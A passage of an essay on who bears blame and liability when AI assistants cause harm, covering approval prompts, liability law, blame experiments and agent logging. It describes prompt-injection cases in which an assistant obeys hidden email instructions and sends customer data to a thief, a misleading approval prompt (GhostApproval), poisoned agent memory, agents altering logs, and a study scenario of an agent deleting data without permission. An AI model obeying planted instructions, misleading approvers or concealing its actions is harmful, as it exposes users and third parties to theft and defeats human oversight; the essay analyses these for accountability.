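One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. No instrument directly showed the amount of cooling water, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a troublesome pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed it primarily on human error.

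Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle to the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

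Elish's account of how regulators certify autopilots is the closest match to a vendor's threat model. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the handover, so when it goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A vendor does something similar when it excludes an attack from its threat model because the user gave permission. Elish also describes a 2015 Tesla proposal for drivers to "sign off" on a lane change by clicking the turn signal, which is almost the same as clicking an Approve button.

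Whether a user who clicks Approve is in a moral crumple zone depends on what the click let her control. The concept covers only misplaced blame, so applying it can't prove the clerk innocent, because we must first decide how much control she had. She fits in most respects, since she didn't choose the assistant, set its powers or write the prompt. Unlike the pilots, however, she had a working Reject button and no emergency. If the prompt named the customer list and the unknown address, it would be fair to blame her for the click but not for the whole loss. If the prompt was vague, she fits the concept well.

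The case for holding designers responsible doesn't apply to the developer who confirms a red warning and switches off all the prompts, because he removed the safeguard himself. It might apply to the Amazon engineer who ran Kiro, if someone else had set Kiro's access.

Users who approved a misleading GhostApproval prompt had even less control than the clerk, but people don't always blame the operator when a screen is wrong. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated the treatment. People blamed the manufacturer, partly because investigators had months to find the software fault before the story became public.

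An investigation that relies on the system's own records could more easily reach the wrong conclusion. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper about errors caused by bad design, points out that inquiries typically stop at a human operator, and that a log may record the design's mistake as though the operator had ordered it. After an attack like GhostApproval, an approval log might show only that the user was asked and said yes. The vendor would then have evidence against her, even though the prompt gave her almost no control.

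### When "bad design" explains something

According to Elish, the accident investigator Jerome Lederer complained in 1974 that "pilot error" doesn't explain why an accident happened. He wanted narrower categories, such as errors induced by the aircraft's design or errors caused by ignorance. "Bad design" can explain just as little, because after any accident someone can think of a feature that would have prevented it, and a critic can always call a prompt too vague or too detailed.

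Blaming the designer is meaningful only if the critic can name the feature at fault, describe a workable alternative that would probably have prevented the harm, and show that the designer could have known about the problem in time. Claude Code's misleading prompt in GhostApproval meets this standard because the program had already identified the right file but left it out of the prompt.

The clerk's case is less simple because no language model reliably ignores hidden instructions, so her assistant's obeying one is weak evidence of bad design. But its maker chose to let it send files while it was reading strangers' mail, when the risk was already well known. Removing that ability would have prevented the theft, but it would also have kept the assistant from sending a document that a supplier genuinely requested. The maker could defend offering the feature if most customers wanted it, but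 it is much harder to defend turning it on for everyone, with access to bank details and only a vague prompt as protection.

Designers can also use the system approach in their own defence. If circumstances excuse the clerk, they may also excuse the programmer who wrote the vague prompt. The programmer may have been working to a deadline that a manager set because a competitor was about to launch. Reason noted that the decisions that create latent conditions need not be mistakes.

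They excuse the company less. Reason observed that people can find and remedy latent conditions before an accident, whereas the particular slip that triggers one is often hard to foresee. The clerk had a few seconds with one prompt, while the company had months to test it and could fix the wording for every customer with a single correction. The company may have missed the problem honestly at first, but it loses that excuse once a researcher or customer reports the fault.

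## The case for charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Some lawyers and economists set moral blame aside and ask who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. Making that party pay gives it a reason to prevent similar harm, which it already has the means to do. A company that can protect every customer with one fix may therefore be the right party to pay, even if nobody there did anything wrong.

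The idea of charging whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, who called that party the cheapest cost avoider. He wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this view, some accidents are worth accepting because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause.

Negligence law can pursue the same goal. Under a formula that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

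B < P × L

A court that applies the formula has to estimate all three numbers. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a simpler test for strict liability, in which the court decides only which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party pays for the accidents, and it makes the comparison instead of the court.

### Vendor, employer or clerk

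Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor sells the clerk's assistant to 1,000 similar firms, each with 20 clerks. Every year one firm in 100 suffers a theft like hers, at a cost of $200,000. The expected loss per firm is:

1/100 × $200,000 = $2,000

Reading every prompt carefully takes each clerk five extra minutes a day. At $30 an hour over 230 working days, that costs $575 per clerk, and it stops half the thefts. The employer can pay an administrator $60 an hour for 15 hours a year to keep the assistant away from the customer list, which stops 80%. The vendor can block the assistant from sending files while it handles outsiders' email, which stops 90%. Building and maintaining the block costs the vendor $300,000 a year, or $300 per firm, and each firm also loses $400 worth of convenience.

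| Who acts | Yearly cost per firm | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The clerks | $11,500 | $1,000 | $12,500 |
| The employer | $900 | $400 | $1,300 |
| The vendor | $700 | $200 | $900 |

In *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, Feldman and Frost used a simpler model in which a precaution by any one party eliminates the risk, so only the cost of each precaution matters. Real precautions leave some risk, so the table also includes the remaining losses.

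The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider here. If it had to pay for every theft, it would expect to pay $2 million a year, and it could cut that to $200,000 by spending $300,000. It would also have to count the lost convenience, because customers pay less for a clumsier product. If the clerks had to pay instead, each would expect to lose $100 a year and would have to spend $575 worth of time to halve that, so it would make sense for them to keep clicking and the thefts would continue.

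Once the vendor has acted, the employer would have to spend $900 to remove most of a $200 risk. Making everyone take precautions can therefore cost more than charging one party.

The answer depends on the numbers, though. A vendor with only 200 customers would spend $1,500 a firm on the same engineering. Its total would rise to $2,100 a firm, which is worse than doing nothing, and the employer would become the cheapest avoider. The same happens if the firms constantly send documents to new addresses and the block costs each one $1,000 in inconvenience instead of $400.

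In principle, the employers could pay the vendor to add the block, regardless of who was liable. But the people whose bank details the attacker steals take no part in that bargain, and most of them don't know which assistant the firm uses.

### Cash machines in two countries

Banks offer a test because different countries have charged different parties for similar losses. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) describes an American court that believed a customer who denied making a cash withdrawal over bank experts who insisted that she must have made it. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed transaction unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks had no such obligation, and they told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them.

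The American rule invited false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. Anderson credited the rule with encouraging banks to develop security measures such as encryption and video cameras. In Britain, he found a moral hazard inside the banks, where dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught. Their thefts usually appeared as withdrawals near the victim's home, which English banks took as a sign of carelessness by cardholders. The banks also couldn't monitor fraud properly because they had no central records of complaints. A vendor that blames every loss on the user's click could miss its own faults in the same way.

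Anderson found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, which banks could correct but their customers could not. However, he was advising customers suing British banks, and he didn't measure how either country's rule affected total losses.

### Refunds for people who approved the payment

The phantom withdrawals differ from the clerk's case because the customers had not approved them. The clerk's case is closer to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. British banks have had to refund many of these victims since October 2024. Seers, who covered the rules for Reuters, reported that no other country required this as of June 2026.

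Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes the rules and their first year. The victim's bank must normally refund her within five working days, up to £85,000 per claim, though it may hold back up to £100. The bank that received the money pays half the cost. The rules protect individuals, charities and very small businesses, so they probably wouldn't cover the clerk's employer.

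A bank may refuse to reimburse a careless customer only if it can prove gross negligence, meaning a "significant degree of carelessness", according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023). Ignoring a warning can qualify, but only if the bank tailored the warning to that customer, that payment and that scam. Vague warnings don't count, and neither do those that "routinely accompany most or all transactions of a similar type". Even after a tailored warning, the bank has to consider how certain the warning sounded and how skilfully the criminal manipulated the victim. Vulnerable customers are exempt from the standard if their vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

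Most permission prompts would fail this test. A box that appears whenever the assistant sends a file is a routine warning, so a clerk who clicked through it would keep her refund. She might lose it if she dismissed a rare, prominent warning that the assistant was probably about to send the customer list to a criminal.

The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to find out whether the rules had worked. Frontier estimated that people lost about 21% less to these scams over the main UK payment system in the rules' first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks returned 65% of the money lost, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* puts the figure at 97% for claims the rules cover.

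The rules applied to all the banks at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Its best evidence is the pattern of improvement among banks that received stolen money. Before the rules, these banks had generally refunded none of it. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Extreme figures tend to move towards the average anyway, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern fits Calabresi's theory well. The receiving bank holds the thief's account and can watch it, while the victim has no contract with that bank and can't bargain for better checks.

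The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), replied that reimbursement "is not stopping fraud" and pointed to a 19% rise in losses in 2025. UK Finance and Frontier disagree partly because they count fraud differently. Frontier used the date of the payment, whereas UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim and also counts business and international payments. Victims of investment scams can take more than a year to notice, so many claims from 2025 concerned older payments.

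Losses rose another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, and cases rose 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Delay is a weaker explanation for these figures because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which people usually notice soon after paying.

Frontier also estimated that the rules cost banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, which left a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the calculation includes likely savings on scams not yet reported and attributes the whole rise in international scams to the rules, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still expects a benefit, because fraud would probably have grown without the rules. Victims have clearly gained, but it is uncertain whether the combined cost of fraud and prevention, which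 is what Calabresi cared about, has fallen.

UK Finance's complaint is an argument about the cheapest cost avoider. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases and a third of losses began on online platforms, yet the refund rules charge only the banks. If a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement more cheaply than a bank can detect the resulting payments, the rules charge the wrong party, or at least too few parties.

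### European product liability from 9 December 2026

The European Union will soon apply part of this approach to software. From 9 December 2026, its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will treat software as a product, so its maker can be strictly liable for defects. An assistant that reached the market before that date will remain under the old rules unless an update changes it substantially.

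The adopted version of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI developers as manufacturers, even if their software runs in the cloud. This clarification appears in the recitals, which explain the rules and guide courts in interpreting them.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, and the recitals extend this to some misuse, such as by a machine operator whose concentration lapses. A clerk with eighty prompts to clear seems comparable. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a weakness in cybersecurity can itself be a defect. The injured person must prove the defect, but courts can presume one if it is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

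The vendor remains fully liable for a defective product even if an attacker contributed to the harm, and it can't use its terms of service to avoid that liability. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Someone who disabled every safeguard on his home computer might therefore recover little or nothing. The clerk's mistake wouldn't reduce compensation for the firm's injured customers, because they are not responsible for her.

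The Directive probably wouldn't cover those customers' losses. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of private data. It excludes data leaks, purely financial losses and, in most cases, property and data used for work. The wholesale firm couldn't claim, since only natural persons can. The Directive would help a home user whose agent followed hidden instructions to delete her family photographs, if she couldn't restore them for free. Customers who lost money would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or negligence.

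This leaves a large gap for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and that the Directive wouldn't cover lost money. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans rules on delegated authority and accountability for AI agents in finance.

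Protection may also arrive late in some countries, because member states have to write the Directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Until a state acts, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the Directive alone.

The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from model developer to user. Lawmakers disagree about trying again, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green lawmaker who remarked, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative",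 favours product-style rules.

### Duties of oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties and fines instead of providing compensation, and it divides responsibility for human oversight between the vendor and the employer. Under Article 14, the vendor of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stop it. The vendor must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that expected one clerk to review eighty prompts in a morning would have trouble showing that it had given her the necessary support.

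But these duties cover only high-risk systems, mainly AI used as a safety component in regulated products and AI intended for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. General coding and office assistants are not on the list, so Articles 14 and 26 usually don't apply to them. A version intended to screen job applicants or evaluate employees would probably be high-risk.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed purposes. During 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a delay to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. With that delay, the clerk's employer would have no duty under Article 26 yet, even if her assistant were high-risk.

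### A draft law in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The draft SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This fits the clerk's case better than the European Directive does, because the firm's customers are third parties and no developer intends its model to help a thief. A developer might still argue that the attacker or the employer's settings caused the action. The Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, so it has no legal force.

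### Careless users and cautious vendors

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) records that many payment firms predicted refunds would make customers careless. Frontier found no evidence that they had. Banks refused only about 3% of claims by value on grounds of carelessness, but they said this exception was hard to use, so the low figure is weak evidence that customers were careful. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the rules. Refunds can't make people careless if they don't know about them, so moral hazard could still grow as awareness spreads.

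Developers who choose an agent's settings might respond more strongly. An exception for gross negligence would still give them a reason to keep the safeguards on, and a small fixed deduction would make even careful users bear some of the loss. The deduction would have little effect on how careful the clerk is, though, because the money belongs to other people. She takes care because of her job and her conscience, and refunding the customers needn't remove either reason.

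Vendors may also become too careful. A vendor that pays for every theft but receives only part of the benefit from a useful feature has a reason to remove it, even when customers would accept the risk. In the worked example, the vendor might stop the assistant from sending any files. Frontier found that banks added friction mainly to riskier payments and that use of the main payment system kept growing, which is mildly reassuring. But banks can't simply stop moving money, because that is their basic service, whereas an AI company could drop email access or offer it only to large customers.

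### Makers who cannot pay and employers who can act

A volunteer who publishes a free agent can't compensate thousands of users, and he might stop publishing if he were liable. The Directive therefore excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds the volunteer's code into a paid assistant, the company is liable for defects in it. It seems sensible for the company to bear the cost, since it can test the code, spread losses over its customers and buy insurance. But someone who installs the free agent directly would have no manufacturer to claim from, and she may be no better at judging its safety than the clerk.

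Small companies are in a harder position because the Directive does cover them. Under the British bank rules, most firms absorbed the change, but one firm's yearly refund costs rose by 2.6% of revenue. One large claim could bankrupt a small AI vendor and leave the victims unpaid. The Directive partly addresses this risk by letting a manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component agree with that company not to recover the compensation from it. Victims can still claim against both.

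Charging the vendor is also a mistake when the employer could have prevented the harm more cheaply. The clerk's firm could have cut off the assistant's access to the customer list in an afternoon, while the vendor may not have known that the list existed. Under the Directive, an employer that only adjusts the settings of a purchased assistant doesn't usually become its manufacturer, so a rule aimed at manufacturers gives the employer little reason to restrict that access. Kiro is an easier case because Amazon was both the vendor and the employer.

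The economist Mario Rizzo doubted that courts could identify the cheaper cost avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises his argument that changing technology, uncertain foresight and the lack of an objective measure of social cost make efficiency an impossible goal for the law. He still preferred strict liability to negligence, because it lets courts avoid these questions and makes the law more certain.

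His doubt applies strongly to AI agents. A new attack, a better defence or a growing customer base could change the figures in the worked example within months. These changes are less of a problem for Calabresi and Hirschoff's test than they seem, because the court needs to know only who is best placed to track them. That is usually the vendor for weaknesses in the assistant itself, since it can see attacks across many customers, and the employer for access to its own files.

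A fixed split, like the one between British banks, would give both the vendor and the employer a reason to act, and nobody would have to recalculate their shares after every theft. The shares would be somewhat arbitrary, so a vendor might have to pay half of a loss that only the employer could have prevented cheaply. A judge or jury would also have to order payment from a company they might not blame.

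## Whom people blame when an AI assistant causes harm

To test how willing people are to blame a company for what its AI did, researchers usually describe an accident to members of the public and ask how much blame each party deserves. The answers suggest how a jury or an employer might judge a clerk or a vendor, but they don't prove who is responsible.

### Accidents with no attacker

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people in the United States. In the second, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system classified a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. After eight hours in the waiting room, she either received medication or died. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

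| Party | Blame if she was treated | Blame if she died |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| Developer | 4.16 | 4.63 |
| Hospital | 4.40 | 5.16 |

Lima and colleagues call the hospital the "user" because it had put the system to work. Its counterpart in the clerk's case is her employer, so these figures are weak evidence of how people would judge the clerk herself. They do show that the outcome affects blame, because people blamed the hospital more when the patient died, even though it had done the same thing in both versions. People would probably also blame the clerk more for her click if it led to a theft than if the theft was narrowly avoided.

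People disagree sharply about how much to blame the AI, and the average hides this. Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their judgments. Of the 993 people in the analysis, 174 rejected the idea of blaming software and gave the AI almost no blame. Another 417 pointed to the AI's own part in the decision and blamed it about as much as its developer and user. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports a similar split. Participants gave the company an average responsibility score of 70, the AI 49 and the patients 43, but their most common scores for the AI were 0, 50 and 100. People with more experience of AI tended to hold it less responsible.

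### A harmless request and a criminal one

The user in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) is an individual, which makes him more like the clerk. In the first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a powerful AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45. They also rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 and Brown's at 42.2.

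Later experiments changed who gave the order and who carried it out, with roughly 55 to 80 people reading each version.

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses to hack | 25.9 | 93.9 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank | 57.3 | 87.1 |

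When the request was harmless, people mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more than the AI, whichever role the human had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as less free to refuse than a human would be.

The clerk's instruction to "deal with whatever is waiting" was as innocent as Brown's request for money, which suggests that people would blame her only moderately. But she approved the transfer, whereas Brown never approved the hacking, and that could make people blame her much more. Her case also has an attacker, who gave the assistant its criminal instruction. In the second row of the table, Brown gives the criminal instruction himself, so a vendor can't cite his score of 86.7 as evidence that people blame the victims of prompt injection. If anything, the score suggests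 that they would blame the attacker.

How much people blame someone also depends on how many parties they are asked to judge. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, although his actions were the same and participants could give every party as much blame as they liked. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered Brown's ratings but barely changed the AI's. Investigators who consider only the clerk and her assistant may therefore judge her more harshly than those who also consider her employer and the assistant's maker.

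In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, by contrast, participants never blamed a piece of property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owner. Brown had only an ordinary account with a system that millions of people used, which may explain why he received less blame. The paper also warns that people who rate two parties together may compare them, and that each might receive more blame if judged alone.

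### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A court can't order an AI system to pay, so a juror who blames one has to reassign that share of the blame to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases involving a $100,000 loss, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not be held at fault, and asked them to divide the 100% among the other three.

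About 36% of the jurors had given the AI some fault in at least one case, which left 97 answers in which its share could be tracked. In 71 of them (73%), some of that share went to someone other than the company: the victim in 23, the user in 31 and both in 17. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage.

The 73% depends on the assumption that the company should take the AI's entire share. Suppose a juror first gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If she simply scales up the other three shares to fill the gap, the user's becomes:

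35 ÷ (100 − 15) × 100 ≈ 41%

Her opinion of the three parties relative to each other hasn't changed, but her answer still counts towards the 73%. Three jurors who started from exactly those figures illustrate the possibilities:

| What the juror did | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled up all three shares | 12% | 47% | 41% |
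| Moved blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The third juror reduced the company's share although nobody had said anything new in its favour. Leakage, measured against proportional scaling, occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

If a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, the 73% is the relevant figure. The 27% is better evidence that jurors actively turn against users and victims, but it may be too high. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the change may come from jurors reconsidering their first answers. The researchers also wrote two of the four cases, which supplied 25 of the 97 answers, so that the company had not caused the harm. Jurors had good reason not to assign fault to the company in those cases.

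In one case, a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix his slow website, and without permission it deleted business records belonging to the neighbour who shared his server. About 37% of answers gave the AI some fault, and one juror gave it 65% for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". When the AI was not an option, the neighbour still received an average of 41% of the fault, probably because he had ignored two emails recommending backups and people expect victims to take precautions too.

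In the last part of the study, jurors saw how their fault percentages would translate into money. Some saw rules with a threshold, where a small change in fault could make a company liable for everything or leave a victim with nothing. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who saw rules without one. Jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just to make a company pay. Those whose answers did cross usually gave a new argument about the facts and never mentioned the money.

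### How responsible the approver feels

People who approve an action may judge their own part in it differently from how outsiders judge it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or one actions to choose from, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. The last emergency always ended in a crash. Afterwards, people with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

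The one-action version closely resembles a permission prompt, since the person could only accept or refuse the AI's proposal. People refused in fewer than 2% of decisions across all versions, probably because refusing couldn't save the drone. The comparison is imperfect because the clerk's Reject button would have stopped the theft. But if she thought the prompt was a formality, she may be surprised by how much responsibility others assign to her for clicking.

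Users' accounts can also be biased in their own favour. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students who used ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for mistakes. Encouraging them to reflect on their thinking reduced the bias. An investigator would want better evidence than a user's memory of what happened.

### When the real cause is out of sight

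The conversation on a clerk's screen may not show why a payment went wrong. Suppose that in January an AI assistant reads a forged document and saves false bank details for a real supplier. In August the clerk asks it to pay that supplier's invoice. It prepares the payment, she approves it, and it replies that it has paid the invoice to the account on file. Everything she reads is fluent and plausible, but the money goes to a criminal. Anyone who reads only that conversation will see a clerk who approved a payment to the wrong account.

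*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, explains why such cases are easy to misread. A stored item can remain inactive for a long time and then affect a decision, perhaps with more authority than it had when it arrived. In January the assistant treated the forged document only as something to read, but by August it was treating the contents as the firm's own records. An investigator who examines only the document or only the payment can miss that change.

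Different faults can also produce the same failure. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an incident that might have come from poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in a document store, prompt injection, a model update or weak controls on the agent's tools. Weak controls would count against the application maker and a faulty update against the model developer, even though the clerk might have done the same thing in every case. The paper proposes an order for collecting evidence, because some of it disappears sooner than the rest.

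Investigators can sometimes test a suspected cause directly. *MemAudit* (2026) describes replaying an incident to find stored memories whose removal makes the agent behave less harmfully. This resembles the law's "but-for" test, except that the investigator can run the incident again without the suspected cause. The method works only if someone has kept the memory as it was at the time. Because a model can respond differently to the same request, one replay without harm proves little. Even a result that convincingly identifies the harmful memory doesn't show who planted it.

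### What a log must record

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts in *Beyond Predictable Paths* to work out what organisations should record when someone compromises an agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds that an investigation should establish which safeguard checked an action and whether a human approved it. Most of the records below come from these two papers. The last record goes beyond them, because a record of approval alone doesn't show what the user agreed to.

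| Record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| The original request and everyone who passed it on | Whether the user asked for the harmful step |
| Everything the assistant read, with its source | Whether an outsider supplied the instruction |
| Every change to its memory and every use of it | When false information entered and how it spread |
| The tools it used, and under whose permissions | Whether someone had given it too much access |
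| Its permitted independence and the settings in force | Whether anybody had a chance to refuse |
| The exact words of the prompt and the action that followed | Whether the approval covered what happened |

In GhostApproval, such a log would have shown the misleading prompts beside the changes the agents actually made. Pustozerova and colleagues also want to keep the agent's written reasoning, which would have revealed what Claude Code's prompt left out. To judge how careful the clerk was, an investigator would also need to know how long the prompt was on her screen and how many others she had answered that morning.

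Such detailed logs can contain the same customer data that an attacker wants to steal, and a compromised agent may alter them to hide what it did. They therefore need to be stored where the agent can't change them, with strict limits on who can read them. The employer or vendor will usually hold the logs, although either may be at fault. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes records that a neutral outsider could verify without trusting either side in a dispute.

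European law requires less. As Pustozerova and colleagues explain, the AI Act requires organisations to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that the logs must record tool use, changes to memory or delegated tasks. Even if the clerk's assistant counted as high-risk, her employer could lawfully have deleted the January entry by August. The Act's duty to report serious incidents also applies only when there is harm, so it wouldn't cover the poisoned memory alone.

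### The missing experiment

Participants in the blame studies did not have to work with incomplete records. Carro and Lagnado deliberately spelled out what each party had done, and Nguyen and colleagues gave mock jurors a line of explanation for each question about causes and duties. Both studies recruited members of the public online, who read short scenarios and answered alone. Real jurors hear competing experts and argue with each other. A security team might also judge the same click differently.

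Outside attackers are almost absent from the two studies. The only one in the mock-juror study was a scammer who used a fake recording of a woman's voice to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. He hadn't steered an AI system against its user, and the jurors couldn't assign him any fault. Neither study included a user who had approved a misleading prompt.

A better experiment would keep the loss the same and vary the attacker's role and the accuracy of the prompt separately, because the effects of combined changes are hard to tell apart. For example, Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, randomly assigned 300 adults to three versions of a legal decision, but the versions differed simultaneously in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and whether the human could intervene.

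In the new experiment, all participants would read that the clerk's firm had lost $100,000 after she clicked Approve. Half would learn that the assistant had made the mistake on its own, and half that an outsider had hidden an instruction in an email. Within each half, the prompt would name the customer list and the unknown address, refer only to "the requested file", or name a harmless file. Participants would rate the clerk, her employer, the application maker, the model developer and, where there was one, the attacker from 0 to 100.

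That makes six groups. Carro and Lagnado calculated that 64 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which is about 16 points on their blame scale for the user. The study would therefore need 384 people, and more if the researchers wanted to know whether an attacker changes the effect of the prompt.

If people judge the clerk by what she could have known, they should blame her much less when the prompt names the wrong file. If they blame her almost as much, they are putting her in a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. If they blame her less whenever there is an attacker, whichever file the prompt named, they are excusing her because they have someone else to blame. The researchers could then show everyone the full log and ask again, to see whether knowing what was on her screen changes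 people's minds.

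## Why attention to automated systems lapses

To judge whether the clerk was careless, an investigator needs to know how often conscientious people miss what she missed in the same conditions. Even a perfect log of her screen wouldn't show that, though it might show that the prompt named the customer list and an unknown address, and that she clicked Approve two seconds after it appeared. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1940s, but mostly with radar screens, X-rays and simulated cockpits, so any conclusion about permission prompts is partly an inference.

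### Long watches

In the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced it in a laboratory.

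Noyes describes a test in which military personnel watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and looked out for an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later experiments suggested that at least half of the eventual loss comes within the first 15 minutes.

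Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in attention. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. Amphetamines also helped briefly. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that the decline wasn't simply due to a lack of effort.

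Researchers still disagree about the cause of these lapses. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may demand stronger evidence before they report one. Two papers published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions, and later reviews have also disagreed. Watchers may also stop paying attention for a while because they look away, doze off or think about something else, and the usual measurements can't easily distinguish this from the other explanations. The cause matters for blame because looking away is closer to carelessness than becoming less able to detect a signal is, although daydreaming is rarely deliberate.

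The decline doesn't always occur, either. In some experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. In another, several hundred practice trials made detection so automatic that performance held steady.

Mackworth's work fits the clerk only loosely, because she is doing other tasks and has to stop and answer each prompt. It better describes someone who leaves an agent in auto mode and watches a long stream of commands in case one is wrong.

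### Rare targets

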